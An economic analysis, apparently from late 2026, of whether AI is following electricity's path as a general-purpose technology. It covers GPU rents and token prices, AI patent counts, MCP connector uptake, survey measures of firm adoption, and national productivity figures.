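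In the week to 28 November, the implied rent of Nvidia's B200 rose by 4.7 per cent to $9.52 an hour and that of the B300 fell by 5.7 per cent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the older H100 also rose. Weekly changes of this size are too erratic to turn into annual rates, but a rising rent for an ageing chip is a sign of tight supply, since better chips would normally push its rent down.

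A higher chip rent does not necessarily make tokens more expensive. Baily and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell design, which the B200 uses, roughly quadrupled the tokens produced per second at similar power consumption. If a B200 produces four times as many tokens an hour as an H100, its hourly rent of $9.52 works out at $2.38 for the number of tokens an H100 produces in an hour. That is 13 per cent below the H100's completed-rental price and 33 per cent below its advertised price, although these rents come from different indices about six weeks apart.

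The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, but demand has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. It says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

### Electricity and the wait for a connection

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion of investment up front and $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spread evenly over six years, the investment comes to about $6.3 billion a year. Running at full power, the centre would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about $530 million at an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise the total annual cost by about 7 per cent, which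 would have a small effect on the price of a token. Electricity was a similarly small part of a manufacturer's costs in 1900.

Waiting for power is much more expensive. If the centre were finished but unconnected for a year, its owner would lose the use of $6.3 billion of capital, about twelve times the annual electricity bill. Servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost, so owners can reduce the loss by ordering them late, but they are in short supply. The length of the queue for a connection is therefore a better measure of scarcity than the electricity tariff.

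Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Enlit World reported in April 2026. In November the agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies growth of about 16 per cent a year. According to Asianet Newsable's report on that projection, delays in grid connections and shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment are limiting growth. Packaging joins processors and memory into a working unit, so a shortage there can hold up chips that factories have already made. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

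### Losses, discounts and rationing

Prices can fall partly because sellers are willing to lose money. For example, a company might cut its price from $10 to $2 per million tokens while its costs fall from $8 to $4. The price has then fallen by 80 per cent but the cost by only 50 per cent, and the company would have to double its price to break even. If it did, a customer whose product is profitable only when tokens cost less than $3 would have to withdraw it. If the subsidy were a constant percentage of cost, the price would be too low but would fall at the same rate as the cost, so only changes in the subsidy distort the trend. Manufacturers misled their customers in this way in the 1960s by selling nuclear stations at fixed prices below cost.

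Subscriptions show such subsidies most clearly. Park (2026), in *Fable 5 Goes Paid*, quotes Willison, who used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day on a plan costing $100 a month. List prices overstate what such a user pays and may not equal the company's costs. Zhu's indices leave out subscriptions and negotiated discounts, so they miss any change in these terms.

Prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help show how much of the fall in AI prices comes from technical improvement. Many companies can host the same model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that these prices fell more slowly than those of closed models. After accounting for cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold fall in price each year to more efficient models and software. Thinner profit margins or larger subsidies therefore explain some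 of the fall in closed models' prices, but the technical improvement is still large.

Sellers can also hold the list price steady and reduce what a subscription includes. Anthropic's subscribers could at first use Fable 5 within their monthly plans. The company then planned to charge them separately for Fable 5 tokens until supply and demand returned to normal, according to *What do Anthropic's recent pricing moves imply for the long-term pricing*, an article in a pricing newsletter. The list price per token did not reflect this shortage.

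### A brake or a spur

Scarcity could slow complementary innovation. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a higher price for the core technology gives users less reason to invent with it. Rationing has a similar effect, because a firm is unlikely to redesign its work around a model it may not be able to use next month. The hedonic index did not fall in early 2026, which is consistent with scarcity, though Zhu does not test whether scarcity was the cause.

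People also have more to gain from using a resource efficiently when it is scarce. Cornish engineers, who had to import their coal, built efficient steam engines decades before textile mills with coal nearby adopted them. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips, so some of the gain came from hardware designed around those limits.

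Baily and colleagues list several software techniques that provide further savings, including running only part of a model for each request, compressing large models into smaller ones and storing calculations for reuse. Without the discount for reused text, the 60-step task above would cost $75.60 instead of $8.34. DeepSeek-R1, which combined several such techniques, accounted for about a third of the drop in Zhu's index in February 2025.

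These savings come mostly from companies that make models and chips. They lower the price other industries pay, but they are not evidence that those industries are finding new uses. Scarcity probably has little effect on a contract search that costs $100, or on a task where checking costs more than tokens. It matters most for firms that want to run many long tasks on the best models. In November 2026 paid token use rose by 79 per cent even as chip rents increased, which suggests that scarcity was not strongly limiting use overall. That is only one month's evidence, and the growth came with lower average prices, which sellers may struggle to maintain if rents keep rising.

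## AI now: patents in other fields and new intermediate goods

Cheap tokens make it affordable for other industries to invent with AI, but they do not show whether those industries are doing so. The most useful patent measure for electricity was a count of crossover inventions, and researchers can now make similar counts for AI. A second sign is the supply of components that help firms fit AI into their own products, as small motors did for electricity and microprocessors did for computing.

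### What counts as an AI patent

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, compared four ways of identifying AI patents in US data, including one from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Depending on the method, AI accounted for between 3 and 17 per cent of US patents in 2019.

| Method | Patents it identifies | Number, 1990–2019 | Recent trend |
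|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Those with words about neural networks, robotics or language processing | 54,000 | accelerating |
| Science | Those that cite AI research | 178,000 | slowing |
| WIPO | Those in its AI categories, covering software and hardware | 159,000 | accelerating |
| US Patent and Trademark Office | A broad set that includes other inventions using AI | 595,000 | slowing |

Together, the four methods identified 732,000 patents, but only 1.4 per cent, about 10,000, appeared on all four lists. Some disagreement was inevitable because the lists differ so much in size. Even if every keyword patent had been on the other three lists, the overlap would have been only 7 per cent. In fact, fewer than one in five were. The conflicting trends are a bigger problem for anyone looking for an early sign, since an observer in 2019 could have reported either a boom or a slowdown, depending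 on the method.

Hötte and colleagues also tested each list for the traits of a general-purpose technology: fast growth, citations from many fields, and patents that combine AI with other technologies. All four lists had these traits, and the keyword patents had the highest growth and generality. Nanotechnology is a reason for caution, because its patents also scored high on generality, under definitions that barely overlapped, and it has so far been a false alarm.

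Lee and Jung (2026), in *Technological impact, generality, and complementarity of artificial intelligence patents*, found that Samsung Electronics' AI patents from 1982 to 2018 had wider generality than matched non-AI patents from the same company. Comparing patents within one company avoids differences between firms, but results from an electronics maker are weak evidence about industries such as mining or insurance.

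### Generative AI patents

Generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code, makes up a small but growing share of AI patenting. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts about 14,000 generative AI patent families published in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. A patent family groups the filings for one invention in different countries.

Part of the increase came from SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, which filed nearly 3,000 families in 2023 that were published in 2025. Without them, the number would have risen by about 85 per cent in 2025 instead of doubling. Families for inventions that firms thought worth protecting in more than one country grew by 71 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the total grew by about 170 per cent. The gap may narrow, because applicants often file at home first and abroad later. It also reflects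 the large share of families from inventors in China, about three-quarters of those published in 2024 and 2025, because Chinese applicants typically file only at home.

WIPO does not sort the patents by industry, but its list of the 25 largest owners gives some indication of where they might be used. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity utility, holds 1,144 patent families, of which 853 appeared in 2024 or 2025. Another utility, China Southern Power Grid, has 622, the insurer Ping An has 2,240, and the German engineering company Bosch has 368. Ownership is only a rough guide to use, because an insurer can patent a general method of producing text and a software company can patent a medical device.

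The kind of data an invention handles is another clue. Between 2023 and 2025, patent families involving software code rose from 339 to 1,616, while those involving molecules, genes or proteins rose from 523 to 766, after a dip in 2024. The second group is the most closely tied to an industry outside computing, but made up only 2 per cent of the 2025 total.

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, compared AI patents of all kinds in the two countries, using a language model trained on hand-labelled patents. The model finds 91 per cent of AI patents, and 97 per cent of the patents it labels as AI are labelled correctly. China now produces more AI patents a year than the United States, but the two countries have become similar in how intensively they patent AI and in which subfields. Large private companies dominate in the United States, while universities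 and state-owned enterprises have a larger role in China, which fits the rise of State Grid. The data end in 2023 and count inventions in AI, not other industries' uses of it.

### AI inside other inventions

A 2021 patent for a surgical device is an example of a crossover invention in AI. The device films an operation and uses AI to isolate and magnify the area the surgeon is working on. The patent builds on two earlier patents from facial recognition and related fields.

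Morse and Nain (2026), in *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, looked for this pattern in 8.4 million American patents granted between 1979 and 2024. Of the 6.7 million outside information technology (IT), about 301,000, or 4.5 per cent, cited at least one AI patent. The share was about 10 per cent among these non-IT patents granted after 2022.

Firms whose inventions drew on AI in this way later grew faster. An increase of one standard deviation in such patenting was associated with 0.23 per cent more employment a year over five years. Sales, profits and capital also grew, but productivity did not. To test whether the patenting caused the growth, Morse and Nain used the number of AI patents from nearby universities and federal laboratories to predict firms' own patenting, and the effect on employment remained. Among listed firms, patents outside information technology had a slightly higher market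 value if they cited an AI patent, but patents within information technology did not. One would expect this if AI is worth more when combined with another industry's knowledge.

The 10 per cent figure could be too high, because one citation is enough to count and the list of AI classes includes one for digital computers in general, so some of these inventions may use only ordinary computing. It could also be too low, because Morse and Nain could not trace citations to foreign patents and would miss inventors who use AI without citing it. Ampex's tape recorder, similarly, depended on electricity but cited no electrical patents. The figure is weak evidence about generative AI, because patents granted in 2023 and 2024 mostly come from applications filed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

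Firms can also use AI to invent products that contain no AI. Microsoft's scientists, for example, used AI models and physics simulations to screen 32.6 million possible materials for a battery electrolyte. They chose 18 to try in the laboratory and had a working electrolyte in less than nine months. The example comes from *AI and Productivity*, in which Acharya, Shao and Xu studied 2,600 listed American companies outside finance and the 791,040 patents they applied for between 2011 and 2021. They used a database of corporate computer systems to find when each company first installed an AI product. They then compared companies that first installed one in a given year with companies that had not yet installed any.

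After installation, the adopters' patenting rose relative to that of other firms, though it had not been rising faster beforehand. The new patents received more citations, and from a wider range of fields. Large and high-technology firms did not benefit more than others, which suggests that firms outside computing can make these gains too. Adopters' total factor productivity ended up about 9 per cent higher than that of other firms, partly because productivity fell at the other firms.

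This result need not conflict with Morse and Nain's finding of growth without higher productivity, because the two studies measure different things. Putting AI into a surgical device gives its maker a better product to sell, while using AI in research can make each invention cheaper.

Acharya and colleagues' results also end before generative AI. Installation records do not show whether researchers used the products. Companies may install AI at the same time as they expand their research, which would exaggerate AI's estimated effect. To test for this, Acharya and colleagues predicted adoption from firms' existing hiring links with universities strong in AI, and the results held.

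### Why patents arrive late

Patent offices usually keep an application secret for 18 months, so in early December 2026 an outsider could see most applications filed up to about June 2025 but few filed later. WIPO's count for 2025 mainly reflects applications filed from mid-2023 to mid-2024, when far fewer firms were using AI agents.

Sorting patents by field takes longer still. WIPO's annual report of November 2026 gave a total of 3.9 million applications for 2025 but shares by field only for 2024, when computer technology led with 13 per cent of published applications (Xinhua, *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads*, 2026).

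Granted patents take two to three years to appear, and citations take years more. Counts of grants are much smaller than counts of applications. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports a tally by the data company IFI CLAIMS, which also found that filings on AI agents were accelerating. WIPO counted more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, including applications that may never be granted.

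Developers never file patents on much of their AI work. OpenAI held only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, and WIPO infers that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. Other developers publish their code for anyone to use. Cornish steam engineers also stopped patenting while they were building the world's best engines. But AI may increase the number of filings by making applications cheaper to write. Acharya and colleagues review work by researchers who worry that AI-assisted patenting will congest the patent system and make patent documents less informative.

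### New combinations of software libraries

Programmers' public code is available within days, which makes it a much faster measure. Most programs rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as numerical calculation or building a website. A programmer who starts using a new library, or uses two together for the first time, is probably attempting something new. Tracking these changes resembles Petralia's count of the patent classes that electricity shared with other technologies.

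In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise functions (self-contained blocks of code) written by AI. They applied it to 80 million contributions to projects in the programming language Python on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 per cent of the functions that American contributors submitted.

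They then compared each programmer's output at different levels of AI use. Using AI for 30 per cent of functions was associated with 2.4 per cent more contributions, 2.2 per cent more new libraries and 3.5 per cent more new combinations of libraries. Part of the rise in combinations is automatic, because someone who adds a sixth library to five creates up to five new pairs. But some combinations were new to everyone, not only to the programmer.

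These effects are small, and Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to establish causes. For example, an unfamiliar project may lead a programmer to use both AI and a new library. The data also cover only open-source Python, so they show invention within software, which was bound to be among the first industries to use AI. Sorting libraries by the industry they serve, such as genetics or engineering, would bring the measure closer to a count of crossover inventions.

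### A standard connector

A language model cannot read a company's calendar or change a drawing in a design program unless someone has written a link between them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open-source software in November 2024, is a standard for these links. Connecting 10 AI applications to 1,000 other programs could take 10,000 separate links without a standard, but with one it takes only 1,010 implementations, one for each application and program.

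Use of the connector has grown quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, who help run the project, report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026) that its official toolkits were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. That is a doubling about every four months. Totals depend on which toolkits the publisher includes. On the same day in July, monthly downloads were over 400 million according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) and close to 500 million according to the Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap*.

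Downloads greatly exceed the number of people using the toolkits, because automated systems often download a package again each time they test a program. A firm that runs 50 such tests a day could account for 1,500 downloads a month without building anything new. Calls to connected programs are better evidence of use. ChatGPT users generated 98 times as many in August 2026 as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) by the Agentic AI Foundation, which has overseen the protocol since December 2025. But January's level may have been low, and OpenAI was expanding the feature at the time. One request can also produce several calls, for example to a calendar, an email account and a file store.

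A third measure is the number of connected programs. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites two public directories, one listing more than 21,000 connectors and the other more than 23,000. Neither includes the connectors that companies build for their own staff, which are probably most closely tied to changes in how firms work.

The connectors that Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe extend well beyond office software. The 3D design program Blender has an official connector, and the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the animation program Cinema 4D added theirs in September 2026. Another connector lets people direct robots, including robot dogs and industrial machines, in ordinary language. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations by October, including the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. Membership is a weaker sign of complementary innovation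 than a product, because joining a standards body takes little effort compared with redesigning work.

### Connectors, motors and microprocessors

Downloads of connector toolkits have grown much faster than the number of electric motors in American factories did before the productivity surge, when it took about five years to double. But a factory paid for each motor and kept it for years, while the toolkits are free and one developer can download them hundreds of times, so the motor count was stronger evidence that firms had committed money to a new way of working.

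A connector is more like the alternating-current standard, which let one maker's motor run on many utilities' power. That standard mattered a great deal, but alternating-current motors went on sale 27 years before the surge. The robot connector also works without any change to the robot's existing code, like the single motor that the Ponemah mill put on its old shafts.

The closest equivalent of the microprocessor is the language model, a standard component that buyers rent and program in plain language or code.

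### Toolkits, computing contracts and training environments

Agent toolkits supply parts of an agent that most firms would otherwise write themselves, such as the code for planning a task, calling other programs and checking the result. Public registries also count downloads of these packages, though the counts may again include automated tests. Some toolkits serve a particular industry, such as Nvidia's Isaac kit for robotics, and their downloads would be more informative than the total.

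Rented computing is easier to track because data companies publish its price. A contract on that price lets a firm protect itself against a rise. Suppose a company plans to rent 100 H100 chips for 1,000 hours. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the price of completed rentals in mid-October 2026, this would cost $274,000. If the price rises to $3.50, the rental will cost $350,000, but a contract fixed at $2.74 would pay the company the extra $76,000. The company could then plan a product without risking a rise in its computing costs.

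Both sides would first have to agree on the price used to settle the contract. Using the advertised rate of $3.53 instead would change the value of this contract by $79,000, more than the protection in the example. The number of outstanding contracts would be a useful data series, especially if it separated AI companies and traders from firms in other industries that need computing for their own products.

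Training environments are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop or an accounting program, where a model practises tasks and receives a score. AI laboratories buy them from specialist firms, usually under private contracts, so sales are hard to count. This market is a weaker sign of complementary innovation than the market for connectors, because growing sales would show laboratories spending more to improve the core technology rather than shops or accountants inventing with it.

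### Has knock-on innovation begun?

Baily and colleagues argue that it has, first because generative AI has the traits of a general-purpose technology, including "knock-on innovations", their term for complementary innovations. They give ChatGPT as an example because it let people without programming skills use a language model. Their other examples include assistants inside office software, agents that handle medical appointments and insurance claims, and tools that take over whole programming tasks.

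Generative AI is also an invention in the method of invention, a tool that, like the microscope, makes research more productive. It can fill gaps in imperfect images, simulate drug trials and generate many designs for a product at once. If this is right, AI will speed up complementary innovations in other fields, including some that do not contain AI.

The evidence for the first part comes mostly from companies that sell AI or software. ChatGPT, coding assistants and Nvidia's robotics kit are complementary innovations, but they come from too few industries to count as a complementary wave. Baily and colleagues' patent evidence is also weaker than it looks, because American AI patenting rose by 50 per cent soon after 2018 and has stayed near that level since 2019, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT. Patents in language, vision and speech rose further, which supports their argument. From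 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter also began to mention AI in connection with research when speaking to investors, though such mentions are weaker evidence than investment.

Bresnahan (2024) is more doubtful in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (GPT here means general-purpose technology). The early commercial uses of AI, at companies such as Amazon and Google, were extremely profitable but narrow. He argues that similar uses across the economy would cause a growth boom, but that spreading them to many industries will take further innovations. Baily and colleagues partly agree. They cite his observation that AI had spread mainly among firms that needed little complementary innovation, such as those that had been digital from the start, and they expect the same firms to lead with generative AI.

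The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether other firms can do the co-invention. Generative AI has made part of it easier than in the period Bresnahan studied. Staff can instruct a model in ordinary language, and a standard connector saves a firm from writing every link itself. Electricity companies' patents and the growing share of non-computing patents that cite AI suggest that invention has moved beyond digital companies. But these patents don't show that utilities or manufacturers have changed how their people work, which was the slow and expensive part of adopting both electric motors and business computers. On the evidence so far, Baily and colleagues are right that knock-on innovation has begun, particularly in software and design, but Bresnahan's doubt still applies to most other industries.

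Baily and colleagues give another reason even a real wave could be hard to detect in productivity figures. The gains from earlier machine learning may be fading, so generative AI would have to match them just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

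## AI now: adoption, spending and reorganisation inside firms

A firm can use AI without changing how it works, much as the Ponemah mill used a new electric motor to drive its old shafts. Most surveys count any use of AI, and their estimates of adoption range from a quarter of firms to nine in ten. Few distinguish firms that have bought a chatbot from firms that have redesigned jobs.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

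Baily and colleagues compare a US Census Bureau survey, which found about 17 per cent of American firms using AI in March 2026, with one by the consultancy McKinsey, which found 88 per cent in November 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the Census figure for March nearer 19 per cent than 17, and gives 25.0 per cent for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. Benaich (2026) reports in *AI adoption in 2026* that McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026 again found nearly nine in ten.

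Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the Census Bureau and McKinsey figures to differences in who responds. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, very few of them large. McKinsey relies on people who are willing to respond, and 36 per cent of its 1,719 respondents in 2026 worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

Firm size cannot explain the whole gap, however. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six Census surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The rate is probably higher among the very largest firms, but 40.7 per cent is still less than half of McKinsey's figure. People interested in AI may also be more likely to answer a consultancy's questions about it.

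Counting employees instead of firms explains only a small part of the gap between surveys of AI adoption. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, compares three measures from the end of 2025: 18 per cent of firms in the Census survey, 41 per cent of workers in a survey about generative AI, and 78 per cent in a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. He attributes the last figure to weighting, which counts a large company more than a small one. But when Census researchers weighted their own survey by employment, they got only 32 per cent. Most of the gap must therefore come from who responds and what they count as use.

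| Measure | Period | Result | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | to 1 Nov 2026 | 25% | Firms that used AI in the previous two weeks |
| Census survey, by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | Workers whose firm uses AI |
| Survey of workers | end of 2025 | 41% | Workers who use generative AI in their job |
| Payments through Ramp | Sept 2026 | 56% | Firms that paid for an AI product that month |
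| Atlanta Fed, by employment | end of 2025 | 78% | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to an executive |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% | Respondents whose organisation uses AI regularly in at least one function |

Ramp handles businesses' spending, so its figure comes from actual payments. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this figure as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's customers.

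Measured adoption also depends on the wording of the question. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) describes a change the Census Bureau made in November 2025. Until then it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 18 per cent. Joining the two series would show adoption nearly doubling in weeks. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The first result was 0.4 points lower than the one before, but the figure had once dropped 1.4 points between surveys under the previous wording, so the new term has had no clear effect.

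The share of American firms reporting AI use on the broader survey question, which has run for one year, rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in 46 weeks. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in about three years. In May 2026, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and about 14 per cent in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

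Most of this use is light. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of the firms surveyed, 69 per cent used AI, and the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

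### Firms that go further

The best evidence on the difference between using AI and reorganising around it comes from extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether firms use AI at all, which business functions they use it in, and which tasks their workers do with it. Firms that used AI in more functions, and those that made operational investments for it, were more likely to report a fall in employment. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link with a fall in employment after controlling for the other two factors.

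Few firms have seen AI change their headcount so far. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 per cent of firms answering in the winter of 2025–26 saw no effect over six months, while 2.3 per cent saw an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. Two years earlier, 94.6 per cent had reported no effect. Headcount is an imperfect measure of reorganisation, because a firm can rearrange all its jobs and keep the same number of people.

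Job advertisements give an earlier view, since a firm that plans to work differently usually has to hire for it. Using data from Lightcast, a company that collects online postings, Baily and colleagues report that 31 per cent of postings in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills in May 2026, up from 10 per cent in 2021. The average across all sectors, including information, was 7 per cent. If information firms placed 3 per cent of all postings, the share elsewhere would be about 6 per cent. Postings are easy to write, and an employer may add "AI" to attract applicants, so even 6 per cent probably overstates the share of jobs that are new in kind.

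Job postings can also help to rank technologies before anyone knows which will succeed. In *Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) argued that patent-based methods depend on hindsight and so reach managers too late. They used online job postings to compare a set of emerging technologies, and checked the approach against patent measures. Machine learning and related data-science tools ranked as relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. Because the outcome for these technologies was still unknown, the study could not show how often a high rank turns out to be a false alarm. It also covers machine learning before ChatGPT, and demand for specialists who build models differs from demand for clerks who can use them.

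### Buying AI and building with it

*Artificial Intelligence, Complementary Assets and Productivity* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2023) compared French firms that developed their own AI systems with those that bought them. Firms that used AI were more productive than others, but the researchers attributed the buyers' advantage to the fact that productive, highly digital firms were the ones buying AI. For developers, a positive link between AI use and productivity remained after they accounted for this. That would be expected if the gains come from a firm's own inventive work, though the study predates the current generation of language models, which are much easier to adapt without developing anything.

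A firm that buys an AI model can still invent with it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, adapted an AI assistant it bought from SAP. KPMG's staff searched some three million documents for those worth giving to the assistant, including 200,000 pages on how the firm had moved clients' software in the past. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Competitors can buy the same assistant, but they don't have KPMG's documents. Bresnahan and Greenstein described this kind of co-invention for business computers, but most surveys would record KPMG simply as a user. The example comes from a collection of showcase projects, so it shows that such co-invention is possible but not how common it is.

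Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the firms used it for. Castellacci therefore proposes counting applications instead of firms, and recording whether each application is new to its market and whether the firm built or bought the technology. Governments already keep lists that would allow such a count for their own agencies, and the American list has 3,611 entries.

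Spending on training and data is harder to measure than adoption. The US national accounts have no line for AI, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis acknowledges in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. The large AI-related sums they do record are for data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, describes a sharp rise in that investment while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Data centres add to the supply of AI, but spending on them is little indication of whether its customers are reorganising.

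### Looking for the dip

If firms are paying for reorganisation that their accounts don't capture, their measured performance should fall before it rises, following the J-curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues described. Two studies have looked for this pattern among AI adopters, and both found a fall in measured performance.

McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tracked American manufacturers using Census data for 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI for industrial uses reduced productivity and profitability in the short run, mostly at older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from managers abandoning established ways of monitoring production. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, which suggests that the dip lasted a few years at most. But that result covers only firms that survived, and the firms AI damaged most may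 have closed. The AI these firms used was mainly machine vision, prediction and similar tools, and included no language models.

The second study, Kikuchi's *The Innovation Tax* (2026), covers 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and counts a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mentioned generative AI. Adoption lowered the return on shareholders' equity by 4.28 percentage points. For example, a bank earning 12 per cent would have dropped to 7.7 per cent. The return fell by 5.17 points at the smaller three-quarters of banks and by 1.29 points at the larger ones. Kikuchi had expected large banks to suffer more because their computer systems are older and more complex.

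These losses seem too large for AI alone to explain. A bank with $200 million of equity would have lost about $10 million a year, which is a lot for a small bank to spend on a technology it had only started to mention in its filings. Kikuchi dates the change from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when interest rates were rising fast, and several regional banks failed the following spring. He compares adopters with other banks to remove such shocks, but the shocks did not hit all banks equally. He also measures profit instead of productivity. The data end in 2025, at most three years after the release, and show no recovery, so we cannot tell from them whether gains will follow the losses, as in a J-curve.

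Surveys of managers show no comparable dip. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over three years. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 McKinsey finding that more than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company earnings. A firm that had moved many people onto reorganisation should have noticed the cost, so the likeliest explanation is that most firms have not yet reorganised much.

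*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on another survey of American executives, who were more optimistic. They reported positive effects of AI and expected larger ones, mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. The gains measurable in their firms' figures were smaller than the gains they perceived. This gap could reflect the J-curve, with managers noticing improvements before they appear in the accounts, or managers could be overrating something they chose to buy.

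### What the national figures show

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Estimates for single quarters are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent, then cut it to 1.8. Over the full year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.1 per cent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which implies that the three earlier quarters averaged about 1.6 per cent at an annual rate. Growth was also 2.1 per cent in 2025, after 3.0 per cent in 2024, so annual growth has not accelerated.

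Economists who have studied AI's contribution to this growth have found it to be small. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, and argue that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting effects later. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that AI has raised productivity in the industries that use it, but the result weakens when its economists change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

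The clearest exception is the information sector. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) shows that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Information firms are also the heaviest users of AI, so a connection is plausible. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity growth sped up in almost every branch of manufacturing.

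Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected more from AI soon, predicting that it would add 1.4 per cent to their firms' productivity over three years, or a little under half a point a year. An increase that small would be hard to detect in figures that the statisticians revise by a full point. John Williams, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued more generally in a May 2026 speech, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, that an economy at first responds to a lasting rise in productivity growth much as it would to a temporary one.

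### One figure, two explanations

One would expect productivity growth of about 2 per cent whether or not a productivity wave were on its way. Suppose two economies each had 100 workers who made 100 units of goods last year. In the first, AI raises what each worker can make by 3 per cent, but one worker stops making goods to redesign the others' jobs, so output is 99 × 1.03, or about 102 units. In the second, nobody reorganises work, and ordinary progress raises output by 2 per cent, also to 102. Official productivity grows by 2 per cent in both, but only the first economy has redesigned jobs in a way that will raise output later.

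Past experience also supports the pessimistic explanation. Baily and colleagues point out that productivity growth stayed modest while firms adopted machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones, and generative AI may prove no more important than they were.

One way to test the optimistic explanation is to estimate how much unrecorded work it requires. About 160 million people work in the United States, so hiding one percentage point of growth in a single year would take the equivalent of 1.6 million full-time workers moving into unrecorded work. If the firms that use AI employ a third of all workers, they would have to divert about 3 per cent of their staff time, or an hour and a quarter per employee each week. To hide another point the next year, they would have to divert a further 3 per cent.

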